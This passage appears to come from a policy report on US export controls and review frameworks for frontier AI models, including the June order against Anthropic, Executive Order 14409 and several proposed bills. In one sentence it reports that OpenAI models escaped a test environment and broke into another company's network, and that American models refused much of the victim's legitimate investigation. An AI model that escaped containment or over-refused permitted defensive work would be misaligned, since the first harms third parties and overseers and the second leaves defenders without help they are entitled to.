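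How much a five-month delay helps defenders depends on how often they update their systems. A browser that updates itself every few weeks benefits a great deal, while a water plant that updates its control system every few years hardly benefits at all. The delay must also hold back attackers more than defenders. An order that removes a model from foreign hospitals and banks, as the June order did, denies them the preparation time that would justify the order.

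Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative may move risks elsewhere, because users turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers and unmonitored models. The evidence is indirect and includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organizations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Neither shows what a foreign government or criminal group would do if it lost access to one American model. The argument is stronger now that a comparable model can be downloaded, because the provider has no record of what users do after they switch to it.

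Controls are therefore easiest to justify when they hold back the newest models for only a few months, defenders at home and in friendly countries can use those models in the meantime, and officials lift the controls once an equivalent becomes freely available. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's most capable closed models in 2027, so officials would have to review such controls often.

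### Allies without access

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two British academics, write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the June order cut off businesses and government users in friendly countries from both Anthropic models, without warning or any contractual remedy. They conclude that access to the best AI is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. They see this as a growing security risk for countries that rely on foreign models to defend power grids and other essential systems. They concede that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failures still account for most successful break-ins.

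Few allies can build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind these models, and that the cost of the leading ones grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Many countries would struggle even to run large models within their borders. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud data centers in only 39 countries, 30 of which had centers with chips suited to AI.

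Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several partial remedies, including running models on domestic servers, pooling resources with neighbors and keeping open-weight models as a reserve. A downloaded model is the only one of these that no foreign government can switch off. But the best open models come from China, so a US ally that wants protection from American decisions may have to depend on future Chinese releases. The copies it already has will keep working but become outdated, and China's draft list could make newer models harder to get.

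They also want producing countries to negotiate guarantees of access. The AI Diffusion Rule's license exception for companies from partner countries is a US precedent, but the June order exempted no allies. A guarantee would have helped in June only if the US government had honored it in what officials regarded as an emergency.

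## What governments and developers do where the categories fail

A developer that finishes a capable new model has to decide who may use it, usually with no control-list entry to guide the decision. The US Commerce list has had no entry for general AI models since November 2026, and nobody has settled whether a model's answer to a foreign customer is an export. Developers therefore rely on their own checks. The US government has relied mostly on requests and negotiation, backed by the threat of another order like the one Anthropic received in June.

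### How developers decide who gets access

Developers still start by classifying their own models. A developer compares its model with the control list, finds that the nearest entry covers software specially designed to generate intrusion software, and records why a general model falls outside it. The record helps if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later asks questions. But a model that finds flaws in hospital software as well as an expert does can still be classified as EAR99, the residual class for ordinary goods.

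Developers can use identity checks to learn who their customers are. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. Its privacy policy now says it may collect citizenship and nationality data. With that data, a provider might be able to obey a similar order without shutting out Americans, although it would also need to know which foreign citizens have US permanent residency, because export law treats them like Americans. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger, because a nationality check can't distinguish a French nurse from a French military hacker, and an American criminal would pass it.

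Regional blocking is a cheaper method in which the provider refuses connections from certain countries, based on the user's network address and sometimes the billing address. This stops casual users, but not someone who routes traffic through a country that isn't blocked. It also couldn't have satisfied the June order, which covered foreign persons inside the United States.

Safeguards check the request instead of the person, refusing dangerous tasks or passing them to a weaker model. They can't verify whether a network's owner has agreed to a test, so they will sometimes help an intruder or turn away a defender. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network. According to a letter from five Democratic senators, published by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026), the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused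 too much of the work.

Developers address this problem with vetted access, checking customers before loosening safeguards for them. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies. Like License Exception ACE, this access depends on the recipient and the use, but the company sets the conditions.

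Starting with big vendors makes sense, because a vendor that repairs its product protects all its customers. A small hospital running old software that nobody maintains benefits less from this approach. Vetting also favors organizations the developer already knows, and it fails if a partner's employee shares a password.

A staged release widens the group of users over time. The developer can fix problems that the first users find, but a few dozen careful partners won't try everything that millions of customers will. In June, OpenAI's closest equivalent to Glasswing was a staged release of GPT-5.6, which the company had planned to launch to everyone at once.

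### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the order against Anthropic. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm summary, reports that the White House postponed a May 21 signing ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness. The final text cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

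The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model".
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
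3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although many summaries describe them as a review before public release. A developer that takes every step may therefore need considerably longer than 30 days to reach the public.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. Because this capability threshold is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model meets it, whereas it could check a frame rate or a count of training operations itself.

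The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the administration's later conduct a "stark contradiction" of that promise. But the promise limits only what that section authorizes, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore use export law against Anthropic without violating the executive order, whatever the problems with the export law itself. Still, any developer considering declining a voluntary review now knows that the government may use export law instead.

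The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### The unpublished criteria

The government has not published the criteria for a covered model. A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete, and representatives of more than ten companies reviewed it in Washington the next day. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release it and that only selected companies would know the details. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported that it was still secret on September 10, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported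 the same on October 13. Conner writes that outsiders don't know, among other things, which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

A few details have come out through people who attended the August meeting. Officials told the companies that the framework applies only to closed models and that the government would not ask to test open-weight models for now, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together, with no single agency in charge.

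Leaving open-weight models out of the framework is odd on safety grounds, because nobody can withdraw them after release, though it does spare small developers a process designed around large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were also largely left out of the preview, so if the government later extends the framework to them, they will start out knowing less about it than their biggest competitors. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

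Some secrecy is justified to keep developers from gaming the tests. Tech Policy Press sensibly suggests that the government could keep the technical details classified but publish the kinds of capability that make a model covered, the standard of evidence, and the process the NSA director follows. Developers could then at least guess whether to ask if their model is covered.

### GPT-5.6 and the June 30 commitments

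OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 shows how the voluntary approach worked before the framework existed. The company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before launch. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Officials reportedly approved the participants one by one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

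The restriction delayed general access by at least 12 days, and there is no public sign of a formal order. It was much less disruptive than the action against Anthropic because no customer had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a "repeatable process". But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Anthropic had to shut down its models, so it is hard to know how free it felt to refuse.

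Anthropic's models came back on different terms. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company made three commitments when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30:

- To detect and address security risks proactively.
- To help develop standards for future models.
- To report malicious activity to the government.

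The reporting commitment is the most concrete of the three, because a hosted provider can see what its customers do. The other two are hard to measure. Public accounts don't specify how serious a bypass must be to require a fix or how quickly Anthropic must fix it, so the company can't easily show that it has complied. The government can also reimpose the controls if circumstances change, which could include events the company can't prevent, such as the discovery of a new technique for getting around safeguards. Although no license requirement is in force, Anthropic in practice has a permission that the government can withdraw.

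### The case for and against acting by letter

When officials learn that a model may help people break into power companies, they can't wait for a public rulemaking. They can issue a letter that takes effect immediately, without revealing to attackers how the bypass works, and can change it quickly. Commerce eased and then withdrew the June controls within 18 days, whereas BIS took a year and a half to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule.

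HSF Kramer suggests that Anthropic's cooperation may have produced a quicker and better result than litigation would have. That is probably true here, since the only customer lawsuit ended without a ruling. But the outcome is less reassuring about the system as a whole, because a company that can't wait for a judge will agree to terms a judge might have rejected.

The senators who wrote in August objected that nobody could predict the government's next move. They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, and they didn't want the government to be passive. They asked for the public standards, the legal authorities and the process for a company to present technical evidence and appeal. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated bypass from an unacceptable capability and treat developers with comparable models consistently.

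Equal treatment is hard to ensure when each case is negotiated privately. Anthropic received a worldwide order after launch, while OpenAI received a request before launch. The facts may have justified the difference, but without a published standard, nobody outside the talks can check. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models. It also imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the example shows how much discretion an official has when the criteria and the list of partners are secret.

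The senators also argued that sudden restrictions push customers toward Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June order. The share price is weak evidence, since it reflects investors' expectations and may have risen for other reasons. The argument itself is stronger, because a bank that has lost access to a model overnight has a good reason to keep a downloaded one in reserve.

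Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the result to a newspaper as a system of "soft compliance", in which a company can't really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Critics at the Center for American Progress accept that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. They would keep the emergency power, but want Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and access to the courts. Theirs is the better position, because a letter is a reasonable way to handle the first few days of an emergency, but the government should then have to explain itself to someone who can overrule it.

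### What the proposed replacements would classify

Four replacements are under discussion. One would fit within existing export law, and the others are bills in Congress.

| Proposal | What officials would classify | What would follow | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0Y521 entry | A type of model, by published technical features | A license for exports | A law firm's suggestion |
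| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models that pose serious danger | Independent evaluation; government power to block a model | Proposed in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models awaiting release | No release without approval | Proposed in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Models measured against government safety standards | Government testing before internal or public use; power to block release | Discussion draft in the House |

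Mayer Brown suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use 0Y521, a temporary category for items that no other entry describes. The Y stands for the product group, so software goes in 0D521 and technology in 0E521. BIS can use the category for an item that gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, and an entry expires after a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020, BIS used 0D521 to control certain software for training neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images, and required a license for every destination except Canada.

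Such an entry would give every developer the same notice at the same time, which the June letter didn't. BIS would still have to find technical features that identify dangerous models, and developers could escape the entry by publishing their weights. The entry also wouldn't settle whether a customer who only asks a hosted model questions receives an export. It is best suited to weights that a company plans to send abroad.

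The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July as H.R. 9925, had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and gave developers more duties as they grew. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue that had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years would have had to hire an independent verification organization, a licensed outside body that judges whether its precautions are adequate.

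The regulator could raise the compute threshold but, according to the summary, could not lower it. ECCN 4E091, the earlier control on model weights, had the same serious flaw.

The July bill's emergency orders were much better designed. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of contributing to a catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including some cyberattacks. The process had these limits:

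- A provisional order would expire after 45 days.
- A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding.
- The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court.
- Congress would receive every order.

If the bill had been law in June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still have acted within hours, because it allowed orders without notice when the danger was too imminent to wait. But he would have had to say what catastrophe he feared, and a few minor flaws in one demonstration might not have justified an order. The bill also made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped a letter based on a different risk, such as diversion to Chinese military intelligence, one of the grounds Lutnick cited.

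Supporters liked the bill's reliance on outside verifiers. Fathom, an organization that promotes the idea, backed it in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Fathom's Andrew Freedman said that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but that a competitive market of accountable verifiers could. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill unusually promising and noted that it left states in charge of most rules on how people use AI.

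Critics disliked the federal framework's limits on new state laws about frontier AI safety. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary on an earlier draft, considered that draft the best federal framework then on offer but still "net-negative as written" because of these limits.

Trahan's revised version doesn't override stronger state laws, but it has lost its formal Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards. It would still create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

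Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalizing what the administration already does. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff praises the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only legislation can make every company accept them.

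Approval before release is the only one of these methods that could reliably stop a dangerous open-weight model from spreading, because it happens before anyone has a copy. It also comes closest to a license to publish, and would face the First Amendment objections that cryptographers raised in the 1990s. By August, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early limits on models, saying they would give a monopoly to a few companies that keep their models closed. The three have a commercial interest in that argument, but a costly approval process would be easier for the largest companies to bear.

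The **SAFE AI Act** is a draft bill from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

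In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says no industry should police itself, and Maloy stresses clear rules and room for states such as Utah to add their own. Beyer says the sponsors are still asking for advice on the text. The draft comes closest to what Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked senators for in September: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation and no override of state laws.

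Its main weakness is delay. According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. By then, anyone could probably download a model that hacks as well as today's best, since open models have recently been only months behind the best models.

The companies disagree about what should replace the letters. In August, by 高's account, OpenAI wanted one federal standard in place of state laws, while Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and a government power to block risky models. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Any law that replaces a vague power with a defined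 one carries some of that risk, because the definition may not cover emergencies that nobody has foreseen.

None of the three bills is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The administration keeps adding demands, and its AI task force, the SI Force, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

All three bills would regulate a model's development or release whether or not anything crosses a border. A regulator could block a model for users in both Ohio and Lyon without having to argue that an answer on a screen is an export. But a model cleared for release could still raise an export question if the government objected only to certain foreign users.

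### A new model, a hospital and an engineer

Suppose a company in San Francisco finishes training a general-purpose model in December 2026, using 8 × 10^25 operations. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A hospital in Lyon wants to use it over the internet to check its own network. A Brazilian engineer on a work visa needs direct access to the weights to help the company build the model's safeguards.

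| Decision | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a customer under US sanctions | Clear duty | Sanctions cover services as well as goods |
| Get a license before the engineer works with the weights | Probably not required | No entry covers a general model, and a Brazilian engineer needs no license for EAR99 technology in ordinary cases |
| Get a license before sending the hospital a separate program that delivers exploits | Clear duty, unless an exception applies | The program is on the Commerce list, though ACE would normally cover this customer |
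| Offer the model to the government for up to 30 days | Voluntary | Executive Order 14409 creates no duty |
| Start with a small group of partners | Voluntary | The government may ask, as it asked OpenAI |
| Decide whether the model is "covered" | Unknown until the government answers | The threshold is classified |
| Include the hospital among the early partners | Unknown | The framework is secret |
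| Treat the hospital's questions as exports | Unsettled | The June order conflicts with BIS's older advice |

The company's compute figure would have kept the model outside the July FRONTIER bill, but the NSA's test measures hacking ability rather than compute, so the model may well be covered.

A cautious company would ask the government, hand over the model and wait. If the review took the full 30 days and the partner stage lasted 12 days, as it did for GPT-5.6, the hospital would get access after six weeks. That delay is tolerable if attackers are still several months from an equivalent model. An American hospital might get access sooner, because the executive order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help critical infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals, get covered models where appropriate. The order makes no similar provision for hospitals abroad.

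The company could also skip the review and launch at once. No published rule forbids this. If someone then found a way around the safeguards, Commerce could send a letter like the one in June, and the hospital and the engineer would both lose access.

The company can prepare for such a letter by recording how it classified the model, verifying which customers are foreign and building a way to cut off one group of customers while still serving the rest. The hospital can keep a second tool ready, which HSF Kramer advises for businesses that depend on American models. A contract clause promising notice of a shutdown would help little, since the developer itself may get only 90 minutes' notice.
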